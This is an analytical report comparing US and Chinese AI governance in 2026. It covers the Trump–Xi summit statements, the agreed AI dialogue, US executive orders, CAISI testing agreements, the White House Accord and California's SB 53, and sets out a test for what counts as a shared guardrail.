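# Do the United States and China share a baseline of AI safety guardrails?

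## What "standard guardrails" could mean and how to test whether they are shared

Officials and journalists use "guardrails" to mean the laws, technical standards and company promises intended to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing serious harm. The United States and China, which lead the world in AI, each have their own mix of these measures. Donald Trump raised the possibility of shared guardrails on 15 May 2026, while taking questions aboard Air Force One after a two-day summit with Xi Jinping in Beijing.

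According to the transcript in Senate Democrats' *President Trump Speaks to Reporters On Board Air Force One* (2026), a reporter asked Trump what he wanted to get done on AI. He answered that the United States was well ahead, that China was second and "very strong", and that he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails". Asked what kind, Trump said, "The standard guardrails that we talk about all the time," then turned to what AI could do for medicine and the military and to some "drawbacks" that he did not name. The reporter suggested biological, nuclear and cyber risks, and Trump replied, "Could be, yeah. Could be." When the reporter asked whether they had specifically discussed those risks, Trump seems to have replied that they discussed almost everything except tariff cuts, though the transcript runs the question and reply together under the reporter's name.

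Some accounts claim more than Trump's remarks support. Salvador (2026), in *President Trump's AI Leadership is winning support*, an article for the America First Policy Institute, wrote that the possible cooperation included "biological, nuclear, cyber, and other areas", but that list came from a reporter's question. The regulatory news service MLex reported, without naming a source, that the two countries had agreed to establish shared guardrails for the most powerful models. But the two sides signed nothing in Beijing, as The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails* pointed out. The American aim before the trip had also been modest. In Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails*, a US official spoke of seeing whether the two sides should establish a channel of communication, and the Bloomberg report in The Star's *Trump says he discussed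 AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi* notes that officials did not specify which concerns they would raise. Trump later told NBC, in remarks that appear in HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ*, that he and Xi thought guardrails were a good thing, at least on a minimal basis. When the interviewer asked what "minimal" meant, he said that they had not gone into definitions.

*Trump Says He Discussed ‘Standard’ AI Safety Guardrails With Xi*, an article on the technology site Gizmodo, responds that there are no standard guardrails. It describes American regulation as a patchwork of state laws, with California in the lead and very little at the federal level. The risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, is voluntary. The article says China has put more thought into the matter and published several frameworks, but those are optional too.

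Gizmodo's objection claims too much about China. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) cites binding Chinese regulations from 2021 that require services that recommend content to tell users the rules behind the recommendations. The objection also refutes only the idea that a common document exists. Two countries can have matching rules without one. For example, both the United States and China require drivers to stop at red lights, without a bilateral agreement to do so.

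In regulation, a "standard" is a document with specifications, but in ordinary speech the word means "the usual". Trump's phrase "that we talk about all the time" suggests the ordinary sense, so he may have meant the precautions that American officials and companies discuss among themselves. His use of "guardrail" has also changed. In September 2026 he wrote "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice, according to the L.A. Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026). In November he announced "joint guardrails" with Xi, again without details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Parsing the phrase further is unlikely to settle anything, so it is better to look at what developers in each country have to do.

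### Frontier AI, evaluations and thresholds

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A developer trains such a model by adjusting its internal numbers, the parameters or weights, on very large amounts of data. Some developers publish the weights, and anyone can then run or alter the model; this is an open-weight model. Others keep the weights and sell access. The difference matters for guardrails, because a user who holds the weights can often strip out protections that the developer put in. (The Trump administration has taken to calling AI in general "super intelligence", a term that, by the White House's account in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), Xi accepted as well. Elsewhere the term means AI far beyond human ability.)

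A guardrail is any rule, test or technical measure meant to keep an AI system from causing serious harm. Examples include a filter that blocks instructions for making a nerve agent and a statute with fines. Some guardrails address misuse by people, while others address loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct it.

Many guardrails depend on evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, testers try to make the model misbehave. Siddiqui and colleagues describe a Chinese standard for this, GB/T 42888-2023, whose scenarios range from attackers who see only a model's inputs and outputs ("black-box") to attackers with full control of its internals ("white-box"). A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether the model could help somebody build a biological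 weapon or break into a network, and ideally measures how much the model's help adds to what that person could have found on the internet.

The threshold is the condition that triggers a duty. Since "most capable" is hard to define in law, legislators often use the amount of computation used in training, and they may add a company's revenue or the release of a service to the public. Two laws could contain the same testing requirement and still bind largely different companies because their thresholds differ. Suppose one country's law covers every model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and another country's law covers every chatbot open to the public. The first law would cover a laboratory that builds an enormous model for in-house use but not a start-up with a small public chatbot, and the second would do the reverse.

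### Four kinds of text

Much of the confusion about shared guardrails comes from putting side by side texts that do different work.

A leader's statement is evidence of what a government wants people to think it intends. It creates no duty for a developer, and leaders sometimes admit this. When a reporter on the same flight asked what Xi had committed to on nuclear arms, Trump replied, according to the Senate Democrats transcript, "I don't want to say anybody committed", and spoke instead of "a very good understanding". His remarks on AI deserve no more weight than his remarks on nuclear arms.

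A binding requirement is a duty in law or regulation that an authority can enforce. China's rules on recommendation algorithms are an example. Binding texts can also be revoked. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which directed federal agencies to act on testing, among other things, was the centre of American AI policy until Trump rescinded it.

A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company or a government that no authority can enforce. Companies and their governments do not always make the same commitments. Siddiqui and colleagues recount that at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, the Chinese developer Zhipu AI signed the corporate pledges, while China did not join the governments' statement. Zhipu's signature is therefore poor evidence of what Chinese law requires of it.

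Technical standards are the hardest to classify. They specify how to meet or test a requirement, and they may be mandatory or only recommended. In China, the committee TC260 drafts national cybersecurity standards, including those for generative AI. Drafts can change on points that matter for a comparison. A 2024 version of one TC260 safety standard mentioned the use of AI to create chemical or biological weapons, but a later draft did not.

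### The test

A guardrail is shared if both countries name the same risk, impose the same duty to address it, apply that duty to comparable developers at a comparable threshold, and have someone able to enforce it. A shared baseline would be a set of duties that meet all five conditions.

Risk comes first because "AI safety" covers different risks in the two countries. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) surveys a Chinese discussion that includes the danger of a model helping users write content that "violates Socialist values" or incites subversion of state power. The United States has no counterpart to that concern. Even when both countries name the same hazard, they can be concerned about different things. Siddiqui and colleagues found hazardous chemicals on the test list of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-linked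 think tank, but under the heading of content security, near gambling and pornography. The academy's testers were checking whether a model produces forbidden text, while the Biden administration was concerned with whether a model makes a chemical weapon easier to build. A model could refuse every question on the Chinese list and still substantially help a chemist who asks about each step separately.

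The remaining conditions prevent similar mistakes. A duty to run a test differs from a duty to publish the result or to wait for permission. In the documents that Siddiqui and colleagues read, American adversarial testing focused on dual-use foundation models (large general-purpose models with possible military or criminal uses), whereas the Chinese requirements applied to AI systems of all kinds. If nobody enforces a duty, compliance depends on the developer's goodwill.

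The same group ran the earlier test closest to this one. In April 2024 they collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents and coded 430 passages by risk and by method of governance. They called an overlap strong when most or all of the material showed that the two countries agreed in how they understood a topic, moderate when there were key differences, and weak when most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or emphases. The overlap was strong on transparency towards users and reliability; moderate on dangerous capabilities, model evaluations and adversarial testing; and weak on privacy, liability and risk assessments.

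These grades are useful for choosing topics of conversation, as the group intended, but they are weak evidence of shared duties. Sixteen of the 44 documents came from companies, and two parties can understand a risk in the same way without either requiring anyone to act on it. The grades also depended on the researchers' judgement. Two of them classified each overlap independently and settled disagreements by discussion, but they did not formally measure how often they agreed. The American half is also out of date, because 161 of its 189 passages came from the executive branch and Biden's order was a major source of them.

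A scale for duties needs different steps.

| Result | What the two sides have in common | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Shared wording | They name the same risk | A matching duty |
| Similar duty | They also impose the same kind of duty | A match in developers, threshold or enforcement |
| Equivalent duty | All five conditions hold, even if the texts differ | Acceptance of each other's checks |
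| Mutual recognition | All five hold, and each authority accepts the other's findings | Nothing |

A guardrail is part of the shared baseline if its result is "equivalent duty" or higher. If one side has only non-binding guidance or a company's promise, the result is only "shared wording". If the two sides do not name the same risk, there is no result.

The chemical-weapons case shows how the scale applies to the 2024 documents. Both sides mentioned the risk. The Chinese sources were a think tank's benchmark and a line in a draft standard that was later dropped, and the American source was an order directing agencies to assess threats and write testing guidelines. None of these documents required developers to test for this risk, so the case rates as shared wording, and even that is generous given how differently the two sides framed the danger.

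### Equivalence in poultry, recognition in aviation

The upper steps of the scale are not hypothetical, since the two governments have reached both in other fields.

In its 2019 rule *Eligibility of the People's Republic of China (PRC) To Export*, the US Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), which oversees meat and poultry, found China's inspection of slaughtered poultry equivalent to the American system. The agency began reviewing documents in 2004 and judged the Chinese laws and procedures equivalent on paper. Its auditors then found problems in China with sanitation, chemical residues, supervision and enforcement. In 2010 they found slaughterhouses paying the official inspectors. The agency accepted that China met all six of its criteria only after an audit in 2015, and the final rule took another four years. The finding covers only Chinese exports to the United States, and American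 inspectors still reinspect the meat at the port. The case is a warning for anyone comparing AI rules, because site visits overturned what the agency had concluded from a careful reading of the texts.

The two governments have gone a step further in aviation. Under Article III of FAA's *Agreement for Promotion of Aviation Safety*, which they signed in October 2005, their aviation authorities study each other's standards and practices. Where the authorities agree that these are "sufficiently equivalent or compatible" in a technical field, they write procedures for accepting each other's findings. FAA's *Implementation Procedures for Airworthiness* (2017) followed twelve years later, after a joint review of the certification system that lasted several years, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's answers to manufacturers, FAA (2018). Recognition is still partial. The authorities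 accept certain approvals for parts outright, but the importing side carries out a full technical validation of the first product in a category. Either government can end the agreement on sixty days' notice.

So mutual recognition between Washington and Beijing is possible, and slow even for machines whose failures both sides understand well.

### Choices that could change the verdict

Applying the test involves three judgements on which reasonable people will differ.

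One choice is whether to count state law as American law. Siddiqui and colleagues excluded subnational rules, including those of California and the city of Beijing, to keep the comparison at the level where governments negotiate. There is good reason to do so, since a president cannot promise another country that California will keep its statute, and the Trump administration has repeatedly tried to stop states from regulating AI. But developers subject to California law still have to obey it. Because there is little binding federal law, this choice alone can change a result. If Chinese regulators require a test that only California requires in the United States, the guardrail rates as shared wording at best when state law is excluded, and perhaps as equivalent when it is included. State law should count towards what developers must do but not towards what the federal government can offer,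 and where the two results differ, both should be reported. The same should apply to Chinese local rules.

Another question is whether a recommended standard counts as a requirement when regulators rely on it. The "T" in GB/T marks a Chinese national standard as recommended, yet Siddiqui and colleagues cite GB/T 42888-2023 as evidence that the government requires adversarial testing. They may be right in effect, since a developer has to meet the standard if officials refuse to register services that fail it. But this has to be shown case by case, by finding the law, licensing procedure or order that makes the standard the measure of compliance. Without one, the standard is advice, and a Chinese "duty" based on it is evidence only of shared wording. The same test must apply to NIST's framework in the United States, or the comparison will be biased toward one side.

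The last judgement is whether to count different rules with the same effect as equivalent. Trade law leans towards doing so. Article 2.7 of the World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, as reproduced by LawNet, requires members to give "positive consideration" to accepting another member's differing regulations as equivalent, provided they are satisfied that those regulations adequately fulfil the objectives of their own. In meat inspection, FSIS likewise looks for an equivalent level of protection. On this approach, a country where the developer must test a model and publish the results could match one where a regulator tests it before release. On a strict reading, the two would only be "similar" because the duties differ.

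Comparing rules by their effect is more sensible, but it is harder to do for AI than for chicken. An inspector can measure drug residues in a carcass, but there is no accepted unit for measuring how much a testing rule lowers the chance that a model helps with an attack. A claim of equal effect therefore needs evidence from practice. Without it, the result should stay at "similar duty".

Counting state law, relied-on standards or equal effect can only help a guardrail pass the test. If a guardrail fails with all three counted, or passes with none of them counted, that result therefore holds on any reading. The arguments will be about guardrails that pass only when at least one of the three is counted.

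## Reading what the two governments have agreed

Washington and Beijing have not written down a common set of guardrails, which is much of the reason to compare their laws. Their direct talks on AI go back at least to May 2024, and Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. Most of what the public knows about these meetings comes from readouts, the summaries that each government issues for itself, and from what officials told reporters afterwards. If both governments publish the same sentence, that is good evidence of an agreement, but if only one publishes it, or an official merely says it, the other government may never have accepted it.

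### From Geneva to Beijing

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, which included officials who worked on AI safety and critical technologies. China's supporting agencies included its science and industry ministries, its economic planning commission and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main regulator of public AI services. Geopolitechs thinks Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing AI risk, while Beijing saw the talks more as a way to steady the whole relationship, as climate talks had once been.

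Accounts of what the 2024 Geneva talks achieved differ. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) says the talks stalled and concludes that future delegations should pair senior officials with technical experts. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (from the newsletter aisafetychina) credits the talks with a later agreement but describes the following two years as a freeze in direct engagement on AI safety.

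The freeze ended, at least formally, with Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May 2026. China's foreign ministry announced that the presidents had held a "constructive exchange" on AI and had agreed to set up a dialogue between their governments, aisafetychina reports. On 19 May, ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun added that the two countries needed to work together as leading AI powers, according to *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026). Neither statement used Trump's phrase about standard guardrails.

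US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described coming talks on "AI protocols" as one of the three most important achievements of the trip, alongside those on trade and investment. A protocol can be a set of rules or just a routine for contacting each other, and it is unclear from the word alone which he meant. The Telegraph India's *White House fact sheet on Donald Trump's China visit highlights Iran deal* summarises the American account of the summit, which covers the other two achievements by announcing a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment. The article also lists 200 Boeing aircraft, approvals for beef plants and the resumption of poultry imports, but has no item on AI. The newspaper may have left one out, but its absence from such a detailed summary suggests that AI was not prominent in the American text.

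On the risks the dialogue would address, the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reported that both countries worried about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing AI. This is a plausible shared concern, and much narrower than "AI safety". But the description is the newspaper's, and the concern would count as an agreed risk only if a text from each government confirmed it.

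After the Beijing summit, the two governments had an agreement to talk, which China had announced formally and an American cabinet member had confirmed in his own words. Trump's remarks were the only source for the guardrails, and he told NBC that he and Xi had not gone into definitions.

### A "first" dialogue in New York

The two sides discussed AI again on Sunday 20 September, this time as part of a trade negotiation, three days before Xi began a state visit to the United States. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reports in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) that Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese delegation in New York, opposite Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer. Despite its headline, the report mentions AI only in its last sentence, which says that the teams "also held dialogues on AI-related issues". Berkowitz (2026) reports in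 *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Bessent concentrated on creating a channel for AI incidents.

Four days later China's commerce ministry gave its own description, which Global Times reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two governments had already discussed AI in Geneva, but the ministry's spokesperson meant that the New York meeting was the first AI dialogue under their economic and trade consultation mechanism. The headline omits part of that qualification, so a reader could easily conclude that the two governments had never discussed AI before.

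The White House's security staff and the State Department led the US side of the talks in 2024, but the Treasury led it in 2026, joined by a trade official. The Chinese ministry promised to stay in touch on follow-up work through the same trade mechanism. Neither Chinese account lists a regulator or a testing body among the participants. Technical staff may have attended, since short readouts often omit junior officials, but there is no public sign that the people who would have to write or enforce a common rule took part.

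The move to the trade track has the advantage that Bessent and He meet regularly and both have access to their presidents. The move also fits the Chinese approach that Geopolitechs described, in which AI is one part of a broader effort to stabilise relations.

### The September texts side by side

At the start of that month, few in either government supported restrictions on AI. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that Trump called existential fears about AI a "sick conspiracy" meant to help China. Chinese leaders and state-backed media accused Dario Amodei, head of the American developer Anthropic, of fearmongering to help the United States.

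The tone was milder when Xi met Trump at the White House on 24 September. ChinaTechNews quotes Xi as saying that the two governments could continue their talks on AI, "exchange views on risks and benefits", and jointly prevent people from misusing the technology. Each government then published a list of outcomes. The American list is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes its passage on AI. The Chinese list appeared the next day as Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

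| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
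| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |

Apart from these differences, the two passages match almost word for word. This is unlikely to be chance, because the governments did not coordinate everything on their lists. On Iran, for example, each side evidently kept the wording it preferred. The White House wrote that Iran can never have a nuclear weapon, while the Chinese text held Iran to its own commitment not to develop one. The close match on AI suggests that officials negotiated those passages together, and it makes them the firmest evidence of an agreement on AI in the 2026 summit record.

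The two governments made a modest agreement to talk to each other and set up a line of communication. Neither passage places any obligation on companies that build AI models, requires anyone to test a model, sets a threshold, or gives anyone the authority to enforce anything. Berkowitz notes that even the kind of incident that would justify using the channel is unclear, which its designers will have to resolve.

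The passages do not name a particular risk either. Xi had named one in the meeting, the misuse of AI. The published text closely resembles his remarks about continuing the dialogue and exchanging views on risks and benefits, but it leaves out misuse. Perhaps nobody proposed including it, or perhaps one side objected; the published record does not show which. To reach "shared wording" on the scale for comparing guardrails, both countries must name the same risk. The September texts fall short of that because "risks" could cover anything from nerve agents to political speech.

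Trump himself does not seem to have regarded them as guardrails. At the time of the summit, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The small differences in the table give little reason to see a dispute. An exchange in October would have satisfied the American "by November" but not the Chinese "in November". An exchange on the last day of November would satisfy the Chinese text, but the American one only on a generous reading. The Korea Times took the American phrase to refer to the leaders' expected meeting in Shenzhen in mid-November, which would fit both versions.

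"Established" and "agree on the establishment" differ a bit more, because the first describes a dialogue that already exists. The difference may only be a matter of style in the English version of the Chinese text. Both sides wrote of the "next" exchange, so they seem to have counted the New York session as an earlier one. China had already announced in May that the presidents had agreed to establish an AI dialogue. Counting each announcement as a new dialogue would give two for 2026, but there appears to have been only one.

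### Did Xi agree to say "super intelligence"?

One government's readout of a summit can mislead. For example, the White House said that the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence" (SI), and several news reports repeated this as an outcome of the summit. But Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quotes a social media post in which Trump wrote only that Xi "seemed to like" the new name.

Beijing did not confirm Trump's claim that Xi liked the term. The foreign ministry said that China "attaches importance to the US side's position and respects the US side's wording", a polite way of leaving the US to use its own term. China's list of outcomes and its readout of the November summit both use "AI" throughout. Trump nevertheless repeated the claim to reporters on 20 November, according to KJZZ.

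In both September lists, the two countries agree to build a "constructive" relationship "of strategic stability", based on respect, fairness and reciprocity. Chinese leaders use this phrase constantly, and the White House included it in its own document. If Xi had accepted "super intelligence" in the same way, the term would probably appear in at least one Chinese text.

Mint's page also shows how the claim spreads. The article reports that China had neither confirmed nor denied Trump's description, but a box of "AI powered insights" a few lines above contains the line that the new term "reflects both leaders' views". The automated summary presents one side's claim as an agreement between the two.

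The two texts probably cover the same technology, but the quoted passages do not define either term. A later administration could read "super intelligence" in its usual, narrower sense, which would make a channel for "SI incidents" useless for accidents with today's systems. Any longer agreement between the two governments should include a definition.

### What Bessent expected from the talks

On 10 November, Bessent gave the most specific public description of the dialogue's purpose, in prepared remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The Straits Times reports that he wanted the dialogue to guard against shared risks and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to exchange "best practices" for evaluating and testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command of the technology.

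Testing before release is a guardrail in the full sense, and of the governments' statements on the dialogue, Bessent's comes closest to describing what a developer does. But his remark carries limited weight. He said "expect", so he was describing a plan, and he spoke only for the American side. An exchange of practices also leaves each country free to keep its own, since a regulator can learn how its counterpart tests models without requiring any developer to run the same test, or any test.

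Bessent seems to have chosen this modest aim deliberately. In the same speech he warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries and said that their approaches "will not always converge". MacCarthy and Schonander had recommended something similar in July, an exchange of technical best practices without negotiations rather than a deal modeled on arms control. This is a reasonable way to start, because officials can compare test methods without first settling what either country is willing to give up. But Bessent did not promise shared guardrails, and the dialogue could achieve everything he described and still leave the United States and China with no common duty for developers.

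### What came out of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI. In it, Xi said that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control".

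In Xinhua's readout, the sentence that begins "The two sides agreed" concerns an action plan for the relationship as a whole. The sentence on AI begins with what China and the United States "should" do, and Xinhua attributes it to Xi. By China's own account, then, Xi called for human control, and the readout records no reply from Trump on the point. The action plan might come to include AI, but Xinhua did not say so.

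Trump gave the American version at a White House briefing the next day. He said the problem with super intelligence was that "it may be too super", and added, "So, President Xi and I agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails". This goes further than anything he said in May, when the two had only "talked about possibly working together". KJZZ called it a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would hold back American innovation. But it is still a promise, and Trump did not say what the guardrails would be, when the two countries would negotiate them or how each would apply them.

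Xinhua's readout does not mention guardrails. A White House readout might have settled the matter, but the White House had not yet released one when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared after the summit. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's statement that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but Xinhua's readout does not mention such an agreement either.

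The Chinese newspaper Global Times reported a weaker version of Trump's announcement. Its article *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) quoted him as saying that the two countries "could work together" to establish safeguards for super intelligence. He may have said that as well, but the article's account of the briefing does not mention Xi agreeing to anything, and the article does not use the word "guardrails" about AI.

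Trump and Xi's "joint guardrails" have no joint text behind them, although the two leaders did issue one on another subject. On the day of their meeting, they and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, released a declaration on peace in which they reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The declaration produced only further talks, but because all three leaders agreed to the same wording, a reader can check what each accepted.

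Human control is the best remaining candidate for something both governments want. Xi asked for it in Shenzhen, as he had in Washington in September, and Bessent spoke on 10 November of keeping human judgement "firmly in command". Their wording is similar, but they may have different dangers in mind, such as a model escaping its developer's supervision or a commander letting software choose targets. These dangers call for different rules, and officials on both sides have switched between general and military language without saying which they mean. Human control rates at most as shared wording, because neither leader attached a duty to it.

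### Whether the dialogue met in November

Both governments had promised another exchange no later than November, but it is unclear whether it took place. Before the trip, Bessent said that the Shenzhen summit would "advance" the new dialogue. Neither Xinhua's readout of the summit nor KJZZ's report of Trump's briefing mentions a session, a list of participants or a result.

The Board of Trade came out of the same run of summits. China's commerce ministry announced on 19 November that the board had held its first meeting by video on 13 November and that its agriculture working group would meet soon, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. An AI session of similar standing would probably have been announced too. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy in Washington, told the newspaper that farm trade was easier to advance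 than contentious issues such as AI, and that both sides might want to begin with something that shows results.

The explanation may be innocent. Officials may have met without publicity, or may have planned to meet in the last days of the month. The governments may also have counted the leaders' own meeting as the promised exchange, which is how The Korea Times had understood the American text in September. In that case, the only known results on AI are Xi's sentence about human control, Trump's promise of joint guardrails and Bessent's remark about military decisions, none of which appears in a text from both governments.

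The next obvious chance for the two governments to put something in writing is the G20 summit in Miami in December, which both leaders have said they intend to attend. Trump will arrive with less power at home, because the Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that the result had made it harder for Trump to deliver what he promises.

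## Establishing what the United States requires

No federal law requires the developer of a frontier model to test it for dangerous capabilities, publish the results or wait for permission to release it. State legislatures, beginning with California's, have imposed some binding safety duties on American developers. The federal government relies on executive orders, testing agreements and an accord with six companies, all of which a developer is free to decline.

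### The executive orders

An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It binds private companies only where a statute gives the president power over them. A later president can withdraw it, as Trump did with Biden's order on AI.

The main order on frontier models now in force is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It is mostly about cyber defence. It gave several agencies until 1 August to set up a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and to design a voluntary framework with developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

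A developer that joins the framework can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners". The developer and the government can choose these partners together, and the partners get early access partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The government may therefore see the model well before the public does. Participation is voluntary, and Section 3(c) prevents officials from using that part of the order to create a mandatory licence or permit.

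The Treasury is one of the agencies in charge of the framework. Bessent may have had the framework in mind when he spoke in November of exchanging pre-release model testing practices with China.

The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), calls the order voluntary in form but stresses what it sets up, especially the classified benchmarks and the review window. That emphasis is fair, since Congress could one day make the review compulsory. But even if every American developer joined, the framework would have two weaknesses as a guardrail shared with China. It covers only cyber capabilities, so it would miss a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen. Its threshold is also secret, so Chinese officials could not tell whether their own rules applied at a comparable level.

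The order also directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI, including AI agents, to break into computers. The underlying criminal statutes bind everyone, but they punish intrusions after the fact and do not require developers to test whether their models could carry one out.

Trump's later orders add no safety duties. An order dated 29 September told agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" where the law allows, and to propose a federal definition of the term within 60 days, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A definition would also be useful in the dialogue with China. On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. It has 120 days, until early February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility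 Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

### CAISI's testing agreements

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, evaluates AI models, including some from China, for the US government. It was called the US AI Safety Institute under President Biden. In August 2024, the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, for access to their major new models before and after public release.

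These agreements let government testers examine models before release, which outsiders rarely get to do. But no statute requires developers to sign one, and CAISI cannot block a release if its testers find something alarming.

CAISI's position is also weak. Its appropriation is $15 million, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), a guide to a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act. The draft would authorise $100 million a year, nearly seven times as much. It would also write CAISI into statute, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes. Until Congress does so, the administration can reorganise the centre at will, and in 2025 it removed the word "safety" from the centre's name.

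The June order lets the NSA decide which models are covered and gives the Commerce Department only a consulting role. It does not mention CAISI, the American body with the most public experience of testing. If technical officials from the two countries ever compare their methods, CAISI will therefore not be the body that sets the federal threshold.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its four undertakings, which the signatories call "layers of controls and audits".

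| What each company undertakes | Who does it |
|---|---|
| To monitor what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats; to ensure that they do not hack into systems | The company's own staff |
| To make sure that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems | An internal team |
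| To obtain independent assessments of whether the controls work | An external auditor or evaluator |
| To oversee the controls, receive reports from the people above and see that problems are fixed | An independent committee of the company's board |

Each company therefore checks itself with help from an outside auditor, who reports to a committee of the company's own board. None of the four undertakings obliges the company to publish the auditor's report or send it to the government. Business Standard notes that the Accord does not create a government-appointed auditor or prescribe a single method of testing. The companies promised only to meet regularly to work out standards and best practices. In the meantime, two auditors could use quite different tests and both report that the controls work.

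The law firm Crowell & Moring saw the Accord as a move away from the government scrutiny that Trump had ordered in June. The move was smaller than it looks, because the June review was also voluntary, but officials had a part in that review and have none in the Accord.

According to Crowell & Moring, Trump described this approach as "self-policing", and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) calls the Accord voluntary. Even if Chinese rules matched the Accord, the two countries might therefore share only wording. The Accord does show which checks the largest American companies are prepared to accept in public, and the signatories conceded that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

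### California's SB 53

California has already put some of these steps into law. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026.

The Act covers "frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Most of its duties fall on "large" frontier developers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes these as companies that, together with their affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

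The duties concern "catastrophic risk". The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a listed kind, including expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack that the model conducts without meaningful human oversight, and a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. The Act legally defines the risks that the reporter raised with Trump on Air Force One, and adds loss of control.

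Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists the basic contents, such as the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, with the results and any part outside evaluators played.

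A large developer must also publish a safety framework, follow it and update it every year. The framework explains how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, what safeguards it then applies and how it protects the model's weights from theft. The company must also send the state reports of serious safety incidents and its assessments of catastrophic risk, including risk from models it uses only in-house.

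The law firm ZwillGen (2025) lists whistleblower protection among the main duties of large developers. Developers must not punish employees responsible for safety for reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities, and large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report it inside the company.

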